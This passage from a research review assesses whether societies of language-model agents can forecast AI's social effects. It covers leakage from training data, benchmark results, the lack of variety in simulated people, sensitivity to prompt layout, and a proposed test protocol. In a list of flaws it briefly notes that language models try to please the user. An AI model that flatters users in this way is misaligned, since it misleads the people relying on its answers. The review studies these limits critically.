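| Several agents' answers combined | 0.96 |

The naive baseline in the first row takes one line of code, and it beat a language model that had read the whole bill. Leakage may have raised the two better scores. The 0.96 came from models whose training ended after the dates of 64% of the bills, so they may have read what happened. The 0.89 relied on lists of earlier events. When the researchers audited such events for 50 policies, 229 of those they kept came from analyses that experts had published after the bill's date. Le and colleagues disclose both problems and say that these scores are not a fully controlled test of forecasting.

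They scored the predicted effects on 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and AI laboratories, using macro-F1. This is the average of the F1 scores for "gains" and "loses", each of which combines precision and recall. Always giving the more common answer would score 0.39.

One version used a separate agent for each stakeholder, and another used a single prompt to ask the model about all 34 at once. The single prompt scored better with all three language models, by 0.07 to 0.12. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. Over 20 rounds of conversation about 20 policies, targeted messages between agents lowered one model's score by 0.09, and debate left it unchanged because the agents rarely changed their positions.

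The best score, 0.77, came from a single prompt to GPT-3.5. That model's training text ended in September 2021 and all the test policies date from 2024 or later, so it couldn't have known the outcomes. The success is real, but it doesn't show that simulated societies can forecast, because the prompt didn't simulate one. The ground truth is also less reliable than a legislative record, because another language model extracted it from the experts' analyses. A high score means that the model agreed with the experts, who may be wrong about who gained.

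Le and colleagues also studied what happens when agents talk to each other. They took 121 cases in which a simulated organisation had accepted a partner's proposal, and restarted each one from the same point. The organisation took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases without any proposal, 35.5% after the partner's full pitch, and 40.5% after a bare mention of the action as an option. The partner's arguments therefore made the action no more likely than mentioning it did. A modeller who sees simulated companies and governments converge on a deal should check whether the prompt had mentioned that deal as an option.

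Instructions mattered just as much in a simulation of the 2022 US export controls on semiconductors. None of the 77 coalitions the agents proposed linked American and Chinese organisations. When the researchers told the agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 did.

These results are evidence against the idea that more agents and more conversation make better forecasts. But the three models compared are much weaker than today's best, and a stronger model might benefit more from separate agents.

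### A market for AI models

Dave and colleagues asked whether the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, should keep their questions private so that companies can't train for them. In their simulation, a language model plays six AI companies, a regulator and four kinds of funder. Every month each company divides its budget between research, safety and product. Fixed rules control the scoring, the news coverage and 51 groups of consumers, who care about skills other than those the benchmarks reward.

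Private questions narrowed the gap between a model's benchmark score and its users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, including the one for clinical reasoning. The simulated private questions weight skills slightly differently from the public ones, which can reward a company for something it was already good at.

Suppose, for example, that a company's model scores 0.5 on medical knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If the public test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, the model gets 0.57. If the private test weights them equally, it gets 0.60, so the score rises although the model is no better for doctors.

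The team checked this result by varying the simulation. When the companies followed simple rules instead of a language model, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, which suggests that the language model contributed little to the result. Other language models produced a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. The pattern disappeared when private and public questions had the same weights.

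All the checks compare the simulation with versions of itself. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this and call the simulation a source of hypotheses that "predicts no real market". The hypothesis could be tested by measuring whether the private versions of real benchmarks weight skills differently from the public ones.

### Invented futures

Barnett and colleagues start from short stories, set in the United States about five years ahead, in which AI causes political manipulation, unemployment or sensationalist news. Members of the public suggested remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies suggested for political manipulation can be combined in about two billion ways. A search program keeps the combinations that score best, mixes them to make new ones and scores those in turn.

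To score a combination of policies, one language model rewrites the stories as if the policies were in force. A second model, adjusted to match ordinary readers' ratings, grades the severity of the harm and how many people it affects on five-point scales. If the grade for severity falls from 4 to 3 and the grade for people affected falls from 3 to 2.5, the score is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825 points. The program then subtracts a cost estimated by experts and adds points for public support.

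Barnett and colleagues stress that the harm in question is perceived harm. The program finds policies that make a story less alarming to readers, so a ban that sounds decisive could outscore a dull reporting rule that works better. The results may still help officials choose which policies to study, which is all that Barnett and colleagues recommend.

The *Decision Engine* proposal is more ambitious. Its team wants to build a town of 200 to 400 agents based on interviews, run it for several simulated years, and watch how AI changes jobs, wages and inequality. They also hope to forecast 10 to 30 years ahead, but admit that agents with fixed interview data may miss cultural shifts over such periods.

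The post illustrates the idea with made-up results for two societies of 5,000 people. Inequality falls after AI arrives in the more equal society but rises sharply in the other, where the split becomes irreversible by the third year. The figures are precise, including a 32% fall in "social cohesion", but the post states that the cases are "not from real simulations". *Decision Engines* (Huang, 2025), on the team's own website, presents the same tables under the heading "Simulation Examples", calls the conclusion a "Finding" and omits the warning. A policymaker who found that page first could easily mistake the illustration for a result.

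The team's evidence for the method is also weaker than it looks. The team cites a 2005 outbreak of a virtual disease in the online game World of Warcraft, when some players rushed to heal others and some spread the infection on purpose. Those players were real people, so the outbreak shows that people behave in complicated ways, but it doesn't show that a language model can imitate them. The team also cites a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, where news of a Valentine's Day party reached 13 of them and five turned up, but nobody compared this result with a party in a real town.

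The team plans to test its society on historical cases, including the World of Warcraft outbreak. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of that outbreak, which would be another form of leakage.

### When the agents are the subject

The six projects use AI agents as stand-ins for people and institutions. Other researchers study societies of AI agents for their own sake, because companies are starting to let AI agents trade, negotiate and post messages for users. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these societies are a separate object of study, not just simulations of human ones.

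Lee and colleagues propose four conditions for a true society of agents. The members must have their own objectives, operate under shared rules, act autonomously, and be numerous enough to produce patterns that nobody could infer from a single agent. A team of agents that writes software together fails the first condition, because its planner, programmer and reviewer all serve one goal. Two agents haggling over a price fail the last condition. Lee and colleagues think no existing system meets all four.

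Researchers can test whether AI shopping agents will copy one another's purchases by running the actual agents and observing them. The agents needn't resemble people, although the experiment still has to resemble the marketplace where companies will use them. Researchers who want to use the same experiment to predict whether human shoppers will copy one another must also compare its results with how human shoppers behave.

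The two questions are easy to confuse. Ashery and others found in an experiment that groups of language-model agents interacting in pairs developed shared conventions and collective biases. Lee and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about AI agents. Hu and colleagues cite it as one reason to use such agents to represent human workers, but it supports that use only if human groups form conventions in the same way.

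A full forecast of AI's effects may need both kinds of agent. For example, a simulated job market where AI agents screen applications could use the real screening software, but its applicants would still be imitations of people.

### The case for simulated people

Anthis and colleagues make the best case for language-model simulations of people. They argue that the method's problems are tractable and that researchers have tried only a small fraction of the available remedies, though they don't say that it works reliably yet.

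Their strongest evidence is a study by Hewitt and others, which covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted how much each experimental message would change people's answers. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects. (Anthis and colleagues call this 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83%.) Two versions of GPT-3 had scored −0.09 and 0.25, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.82. If better models keep making better predictions, today's should be well ahead of GPT-4, and weak results from a few years ago are little evidence of what is possible now.

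But ordinary people who were asked to guess the same effects reached 0.84, so many of the effects must have been fairly easy to predict. As Anthis and colleagues point out, the study didn't report how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard, where a simulation would be most useful.

They also cite Park's 1,052 interview-based agents, which matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If a participant repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks and the agent matches 68%, the agent scores 68/80 = 85%. The *Decision Engine* post overstates this as replicating 85% of real survey answers. The result is impressive, but it concerns opinions that people already hold. Forecasting AI's effects means predicting what those people will do after losing a job to software, and perhaps after talking to hundreds of others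 in the same position.

Anthis and colleagues name five problems:

- Simulated people are too alike. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely.
- The models portray some social groups inaccurately.
- They try to please the user.
- They may match human answers by processes quite unlike human ones.
- They may fail in situations that existing research doesn't cover.

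The last problem is the most relevant to AI's effects, since nobody has yet observed a society in which AI does most office work. Anthis and colleagues suggest remedies for each problem, such as richer interviews, training on the results of social science experiments, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a character.

They conclude that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm. They rank experiments that would be impossible with human subjects, such as testing a large change in government policy, among the hardest uses. All six projects aim eventually to inform decisions about such changes.

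Critics accept much of this but want firmer limits. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers' claims should depend on whether their agents vary as much as real people, since language models tend to produce an "average persona". *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that developers of simulations that inform policy must not present simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical output, must not simulate a population without its participation, and must be accountable for the results.

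Both sides agree that settling the dispute requires evidence. Anthis and colleagues ask researchers to publicly register a simulation's predictions, along with forecasts by human experts, before anyone collects the human data. None of the six projects has published a forecast of AI's effects in that form.

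## Testing language-model societies: past events, group behaviour and sensitivity to settings

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, so they usually test language-model societies on past events or on small experiments with known results. DARPA tested the ICEWS models on past events by withholding its records for 2005 and 2006. This is harder with a language model, because its training text probably includes newspapers from any year an evaluator would want to withhold.

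### Events the model has already read about

Suppose a society of language-model agents simulates Egyptian politics from January 2011, and its generals abandon Hosni Mubarak in February. We can't tell from this backcast alone whether the model captured how generals treat a weakening president or drew on news of his resignation in its training text.

A model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. Some researchers test models on events from before the cutoff and tell them to use only what people knew at an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, checked whether models can do this. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For 201 questions, the outcome was known before every model's cutoff, and for 276 it came after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

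When the models weren't told to ignore everything after 1 January 2023, their average Brier score was 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. Giving them that instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters on the site scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, so the old ones weren't much easier. The models' score on the new questions was barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time, so an evaluator who used only the old questions would have mistaken memory for forecasting skill.

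Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of the year, scored 0.136. On questions about later events, which neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subject that matters most for this report. It closed only 33% of the gap there, compared with 91% for business questions, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

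Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations free of later facts 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). An evaluator could therefore find no anachronisms in the conversations of simulated generals even when the backcast is contaminated. Li and colleagues tested only prompts, so methods that remove knowledge from the model itself might do better.

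It is safer to test a model on events after its training cutoff, but the published cutoff date is unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that companies publish the date to warn users about outdated answers, not to separate training data from test data, and that the real cutoff may be a few months later. The model's release date is a better starting point for test events, but using it leaves few events for testing the newest models, which people most want to use.

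Live tests avoid the problem, and language models have done fairly well on them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes ForecastBench, whose questions are all about future events. In its results for summer 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.122, about the same as the median forecast from a group of ordinary people (0.121). Expert forecasters did better, at 0.096, and early models such as GPT-3.5 did worse, scoring above 0.2. Forecasting improved along with general ability, so the 2024 scores probably understate what current models can do. But these tests score probabilities given by a single model, so simulated societies need to be tested separately.

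### SocietyBench

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to make past events usable as tests by disguising them. They used five events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling on banning or selling TikTok, the threat to remove the company Super Micro from Nasdaq, and Donald Trump's tariffs. Their software combined news and social media posts into a dated timeline for each event, then replaced every name and shifted all the dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models tried to identify each event, and the procedure rejects any event that one of them can name.

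Each event has 25 cutoff dates, which makes 125 prediction points. At each point, a model reads the timeline up to that date and answers about 200 questions on whether something will happen within a given period. It also predicts the dates of later events.

The probability score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and the outcome, with extra weight on the near future and on longer periods. Answering 50% every time scores 50. This rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 58 points for forecasting 70% (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30) but 70 points for forecasting 100%. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, and Wang and colleagues found that switching to it didn't change the models' ranking.

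The date score depends on how far the model's guess is from the actual date within a 30-day period. If an event happens on day 10 and the model guesses day 15, the five-day miss counts in both directions, making 10 days out of 30, and the answer scores 67.

| System | Probability score | Date score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
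| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao in MiroFish, a simulated society | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Doubao in LangGraph, which plans before answering | 62.0 | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Doubao in AutoGen, a debate between agents | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Baseline: rate of similar events over the past week | 54.2 | none | none |
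| Baseline: rate of similar events so far | 53.8 | none | none |

All six models beat both naive baselines by at least eight points on probabilities, a better result than most of the older political models have shown.

The evidence on dates is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that always guessing the middle of the event's 30-day period scores about 50. Their published formula gives that guess a score of at least 50, and an average of about 62 if events are spread evenly within each period. The three weakest models scored between 62.6 and 64.9, so they may have had almost no skill at timing.

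MiroFish is the only system in the table that forecasts by simulating a society, and it did no better than asking its underlying model directly. Le and colleagues had already found that, for AI policies, one prompt beat using a separate agent for each stakeholder. The MiroFish comparison used one of the two lowest-scoring models, so a simulated society might add more to a stronger one. Anyone selling such forecasts should still have to show that they beat asking the same model a single question.

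The models were also better at rejecting events that didn't happen (76.1 points) than at recognising events that did (60.3). Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 84.3 on events that didn't happen and 46.4 on those that did. In the terms used for ICEWS, it would have few false alarms but poor recall. The hardest questions were about whether something would happen within increasingly long periods, from 7 to 90 days, and Wang and colleagues think the models are too inclined to predict that current trends will continue.

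The models may have recognised some events despite the disguise. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the probability scores rose by only one point on average, and they concluded that the models had not been relying on memory. The scores would also barely change if the models had already recognised the disguised events. The three auditing models failed to name the events, which is some evidence against this, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model's written answers do not always show what it has memorised. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* warns that language models can sometimes infer a scenario even after researchers remove identifying details. A better check would disguise events from before and after each model's release in the same way and compare the scores.

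Five events are also a small sample, even with many questions about each. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on dates was −4 points for the Wuhan dispute and +21 points for the tariffs.

### The people who start protests

Even a simulated society with no leaked knowledge can give wrong results if its members are too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* calls this the "average persona" problem and attributes it to training, in which a language model learns to predict the most probable next words and so favours common opinions over rare ones. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 chose the most popular human answers but rarely chose any others.

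This is a serious defect in a model of unrest, because unusual people often start protests. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person joins a riot once enough others have. *Complex Contagions* (2017) notes that he paid special attention to how such protests start.

In a hypothetical town of ten, each resident has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that resident joins.

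| Town | Thresholds | Average | Final size of protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Simulated | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Simulated, with one activist | 0, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the real town, the resident with a threshold of 0 starts alone, the one with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until everyone is protesting. The simulated town has the same average and would pass any test that compared averages, but nobody in it goes first. Adding an activist wouldn't set off a protest either, because nobody is willing to be second, third or fourth. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) proves more generally that a single instigator can't set off a large protest under a wide class of threshold distributions.

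The simulated town can also overreact. It stays calm if a crisis lowers everyone's threshold by two, but all ten residents protest if the crisis lowers it by three. A government using this model would see no warning signs before the uprising.

Real crowds are also sensitive to small differences. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) points out that a very small change in the distribution of thresholds can transform the outcome in Granovetter's models, as a one-point change did in the earlier example of a country with four factions. So a modeller needs the whole distribution, especially its lower end, and surveys of average opinion don't provide it.

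Most researchers don't check whether their simulated people vary as much as real people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviews 21 studies, 14 of which compared their simulations with some record of human behaviour. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and most of those nine found too little. Variation matters most for subjects such as tipping points, which nine of the 21 studies dealt with, but only four of those studies checked both averages and variation.

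Simulated people's answers can vary too little even when the model has detailed personal records. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that simulated "twins" of real survey respondents reached 87.7% of the maximum accuracy possible given how consistently people repeat their own answers, but the twins' answers varied markedly less than people's.

Defenders have two good replies. Giving agents distinct personas, as Anthis and colleagues recommend, restores some of the variety, and some questions need little variety. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move away when too few neighbours resemble them, produces divided cities even if everyone has the same preferences, and researchers have reproduced it with language-model agents. Similar agents may be good enough for studying whether segregation can arise at all, but they aren't good enough for forecasting whether laid-off office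 workers will riot next spring.

### Right about individuals, wrong about the group

Suppose 50 of 100 workers will join a strike. One model predicts 90 workers' choices correctly but wrongly predicts that the other ten will strike, so it forecasts 60 strikers. Another predicts only 80 correctly, but its errors are evenly split between strikers and non-strikers, so it forecasts 50. A model can therefore be more accurate about individuals and still give a worse forecast of the strike's size. In a simulated society, errors can also grow because agents react to each other's mistaken choices.

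Itkin (2026) measured this in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using 9,455 recorded discussions among groups of 32 language-model agents. In each discussion, the agents agreed or disagreed with a statement and updated their opinions over eight rounds. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then used those models to generate whole discussions unaided. The table gives the results on new statements and new networks for one set of agents, based on Meta's Llama model. Lower is better in both columns. The group's average opinion runs from −1 to 1.

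| Information the statistical model uses | Error on each agent's next opinion | Error on the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

In this case, which Itkin chose because it is extreme, every addition improved the predictions for individuals and worsened those for the group. Across all 16 combinations of agents and tasks, adding neighbours' opinions to the group's average improved individual predictions every time and group forecasts in 14, though the group gain was clear in only six. Adding the agents' past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 but gave no clear gain for groups. Itkin tested the predictions against language-model agents, not people, so the study supports a general warning but does not estimate how wrong simulated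 human societies are.

Simulated groups can also behave like human groups even when the individual agents don't behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents with people in a repeated game in which each player can cooperate with neighbours or exploit them. The group's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, but the individual agents followed different rules from the human players. The agents might still produce a good forecast for the same game, but a forecast of what would happen if the game changed would depend on those rules, as in the earlier example of complaints and army attacks.

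### Recalling the textbook

Group behaviour can also leak from training text, which includes social science. In the experiment by Ashery and others on shared conventions, pairs of agents earned rewards for choosing the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game to 14 language models and asked whether it resembled any theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may therefore have been reproducing published findings.

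Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make a strong case that recall of training data can't fully explain the results. When questioned, the models all described the game as being against one opponent, not a population. If each pair had kept its first successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of committed agents also overturned established conventions, which agents following a memorised script would have resisted.

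The researchers concede that leakage could spoil other experiments. When they asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, most gave existing research as the basis for their choices. Their defence shows that populations of agents have their own dynamics, but it doesn't show that human populations share them.

### Replicate first, then predict

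Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) went further than most in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. They reproduced two human experiments and then predicted results that nobody had collected.

In the first experiment they reproduced, an onlooker sees a player refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the onlooker. Human newcomers put more trust in onlookers who had punished the selfish player, and those onlookers returned more money.

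The simplest agents, which used GPT-4o, punished the selfish player every time. Cross and colleagues added personas, which produced some variety. They also added a prompt asking agents to consider what kind of person their partner was. With both additions, the agents reproduced the two human findings. Simulated newcomers sent punishers 50% of their money and others 41%, compared with 62% and 45% among people. The amounts people sent to punishers varied about three times as much as the amounts agents sent (a standard deviation of 37 points against 13).

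In the other experiment, groups of four contributed to a shared fund. In some rounds, players could gossip about one another, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone. The agents that had passed the earlier test reproduced three of the six human patterns. Cross and colleagues then added a prompt about the best strategy for long-term earnings, which raised the number to five. A prompt about emotions didn't help.

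This is a sensible way to build a model, but the five matches are weaker evidence than they look, because Cross and colleagues chose the extra prompt after seeing which patterns the agents had missed. Their standard was also lenient. A result counted as a match if it was statistically significant and went in the same direction as the human one, and with hundreds of simulated games per condition, even small differences can be significant. Leakage is possible, since both human studies were years old by then. But the failures of the simplest agents suggest GPT-4o was not just reciting the results, and the agents with the strategy prompt still passed the earlier test.

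The new predictions are the most valuable part. In one, 65% of agents punished selfishness when others would find out, compared with 49% when nobody would. In the other, letting players talk before each round raised the group's contribution from 35.8 to 38.2 points out of a possible 40. Cross and colleagues had not yet tested either on people. They cite a 2020 study suggesting that people still punish when nobody is watching, so the direction of the punishment result is not entirely new. But the 16-point drop is specific enough for an experiment to disprove, and a laboratory could run one within months.

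### Bullet points and prose

A simulation's results can also depend on details that have nothing to do with society. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

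Every agent had the same character, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and only the layout of the description varied. In games between two GPT-5.2 agents, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with a bulleted description than with a paragraph of prose. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with a description laid out as a table earned 2 points more per round than agents with prose. That is the largest difference the rules allow, so in essentially every round the agents with the table must have defected and those with prose must have cooperated.

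The effect depended on the model:

| Model | Largest change in cooperation from layout alone |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would wrongly conclude that layout did not matter. Other changes had smaller effects than layout. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, and changing how agents saw the history of past rounds usually moved it by less than 10 points.

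The same team simulated 100 people discussing the regulation of AI on a social network, each with a fixed opinion, and measured the share of interactions that were between people who agreed. Starting with a network in which like-minded people were slightly more connected raised this share from 46% to 54%, enough to turn a mixed network into an echo chamber. Showing each person ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. Changing how often people were active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference.

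These results call for different responses. Who knows whom is a fact about the world that a simulation ought to respond to, so a modeller should measure the real network. A result that depends on whether character descriptions use bullet points is an artefact of the software, because the formatting carries no information about the people being simulated. The line telling Hu and colleagues' simulated workers that they were worried but not panicking falls between these cases, because it is both an assumption about workers and a choice of words.

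Ye and colleagues call for robustness audits, in which researchers rerun a simulation with different models, wording, networks and other settings before drawing conclusions. They want the strictest audits for simulations used to inform policy. Their proposed report card lists what the researchers varied and classifies each claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or undecided.

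Critics object that every method is sensitive to something and that full audits cost too much. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed checks for their own weak points, and that researchers can audit just the few settings most likely to affect a claim. Even a limited audit can be expensive, however. Testing three layouts, three ways of describing the situation and four models, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 1,080 runs. If each run simulates 1,000 workers making one decision a year for five years, the audit needs 5.4 million calls to a language model.

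It is unclear how common such checks are. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* counts 20 of its 21 studies as doing at least a partial sensitivity analysis, although nine of them varied only one thing. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies and found that none had done the analysis they consider necessary. Most relied on a single run. The reviews cover different studies and set different standards, and a study that varied one prompt could count as a partial analysis in the first review but still fall short in the second.

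Published findings about language-model agents conflict in ways that an audit might explain. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* cites one study in which agents kept cooperating with partners who betrayed them up to 30% of the time, and another in which agents never forgave a single betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts.

A simulation could pass an audit and still be wrong. DeepSeek's agents behaved the same way whatever the layout, but they might cooperate far more or far less than people do.

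### Believable stories

Larooij and Törnberg found that 22 of the 35 studies relied mainly on a much weaker kind of evidence, subjective judgment, and 15 used nothing else. Some researchers asked experts, crowd workers or another language model whether the agents seemed human. Others judged the output themselves and argued that it resembled a known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. The US Army's acceptance tests of StateSim had the same weakness.

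Larooij and Törnberg object that such tests often measure the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a social network usually want to know how a new algorithm would affect it, but many check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. An algorithm's effect depends on when and how people react to each other, and fluent posts are no evidence that a simulation gets this right. The judges are also unreliable, because untrained people are poor at recognising AI-written text. More careful comparisons show that language models write longer and more polite messages than people do.

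We also can't judge how likely a story is from how believable it is, as with the invented weather record that could fool a meteorologist. If a simulation produces a convincing account of a riot for each of the next 20 weeks, and a riot happens in one of them, its forecasts have a precision of 5%.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing between producing a pattern and explaining how the real one arises. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right answers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a barometer can predict a storm without causing it.

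Zhao and colleagues accept that checking a model's predictions against outcomes may be enough where outcomes exist. For a policy that no government has tried, such as a large tax on automated work, users also need a reason to trust the model's mechanism, as they did when they asked older models what-if questions. A simulation's believability doesn't show that its predictions are accurate or that its mechanism is sound.

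The defence is that the field is young and many of these studies were meant to show what the technology could do. Larooij and Törnberg partly accept this, and they also see a possible role for language models in studying stories and shared beliefs, which older agent-based models handled badly.

Some researchers have tested more than believability. In one study that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the developers of OASIS, the simulated social network on which MiroFish is built, tested whether an early like or dislike on a comment influences later votes, as it does among people on Reddit. The agents followed the crowd more strongly than people do, which a reader judging the posts one at a time would have had no reason to notice. In a simulation of public reactions to AI, the same flaw could make a minor complaint grow into a mass movement.

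## Designing a test for a simulation of AI's social and political effects

A funder who wants better evidence than believable stories has to agree the terms of a test before anyone runs the simulation. Suppose a foundation is paying for a simulated society of language-model agents that forecasts protests against data centres. Every quarter, the simulation produces a probability of a protest in each of 50 regions.

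### Eight steps

1. Define the event. Observers of ICEWS could not agree whether a coup was an insurgency. A question needs clear, observable criteria and a deadline, according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting. The foundation might choose "at least 50 people gather in the region between 1 January and 31 March 2027 to oppose the building or running of a data centre". A protest on 11 April is then a miss, and the foundation can list near misses separately if it has said in advance how near they must be.
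2. Name the coder. Accounts still differ on who coded the ICEWS record. The foundation should hire two people who have not seen the forecasts, give both the same cases, publish how often they agree, and let a third person settle the rest.
3. Record the forecasts before the quarter starts. This removes hindsight and most leakage. An outside body should hold the probabilities along with the prompts, the exact version of the language model and any documents the agents could read.
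4. Score every case. StateSim's published scores left out 30–40% of its predictions. If the simulation gives no probability for a region, the evaluator can enter the base rate, so that skipping hard cases earns nothing.
5. Fix the baselines. DARPA's pass marks did not require a model to beat any. The foundation needs at least the base rate and "same as last quarter", calculated from earlier years. It also needs the answer that the same language model gives to a single question, because one prompt did better than a society of agents at predicting the effects of AI policies.
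6. Report onsets separately. One ICEWS group's later model scored well overall but missed all four new wars in its test. Here an onset is a protest in a region that had none the quarter before.
7. Repeat the run with other models and prompts. Four models and three wordings make 12 versions. If each had a 10% chance of beating the baseline by luck, and the versions were independent, at least one would do so 72% of the time. The foundation should therefore name the main version beforehand and publish the scores of all 12.
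8. Set the pass mark in advance. DARPA scored each team on its best three kinds of event out of five. The foundation should state the measure, the margin over the best baseline and the smallest number of protests that will settle the matter. If fewer occur, the result is "too few to tell", which is neither a pass nor a fail.

### Choosing an outcome

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are another candidate, and they look easier to score than protests because several organisations already count them, though their counts differ. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, had counted 214,218 by the end of November, including 20,992 that month, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary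 of the figures. Challenger's total to October was therefore about 193,000, and Goldman's was 8% higher. The gap can be much larger. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, a page last updated in October 2026, lists more than 170,000 people affected in 2026, when Challenger had about 120,000. Some of that difference may come from counting other countries.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Challenger counted 38,579 AI-attributed job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and almost 21,000 in November. It had counted 31,039 in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so a forecast for October 2026 that repeated the previous year's figure would have been about 25 times too high.

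One company's plans can sharply change a region's total of announced job cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, attributes 15,790 announced cuts from all causes to Ohio in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, headquartered there, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, which probably explains most of the rise. To predict Ohio's total, a simulation of workers would have had to predict one company's plan, and many of those jobs will still exist for years.

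All these counts depend on the reason an employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's figures do not independently measure what caused each cut. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, Fortune called the cuts arguably AI-linked, but Amazon's chief executive said they were "not even really AI-driven". A coder would have to decide whether to count those jobs, which equal 45% of Challenger's AI total for the month.

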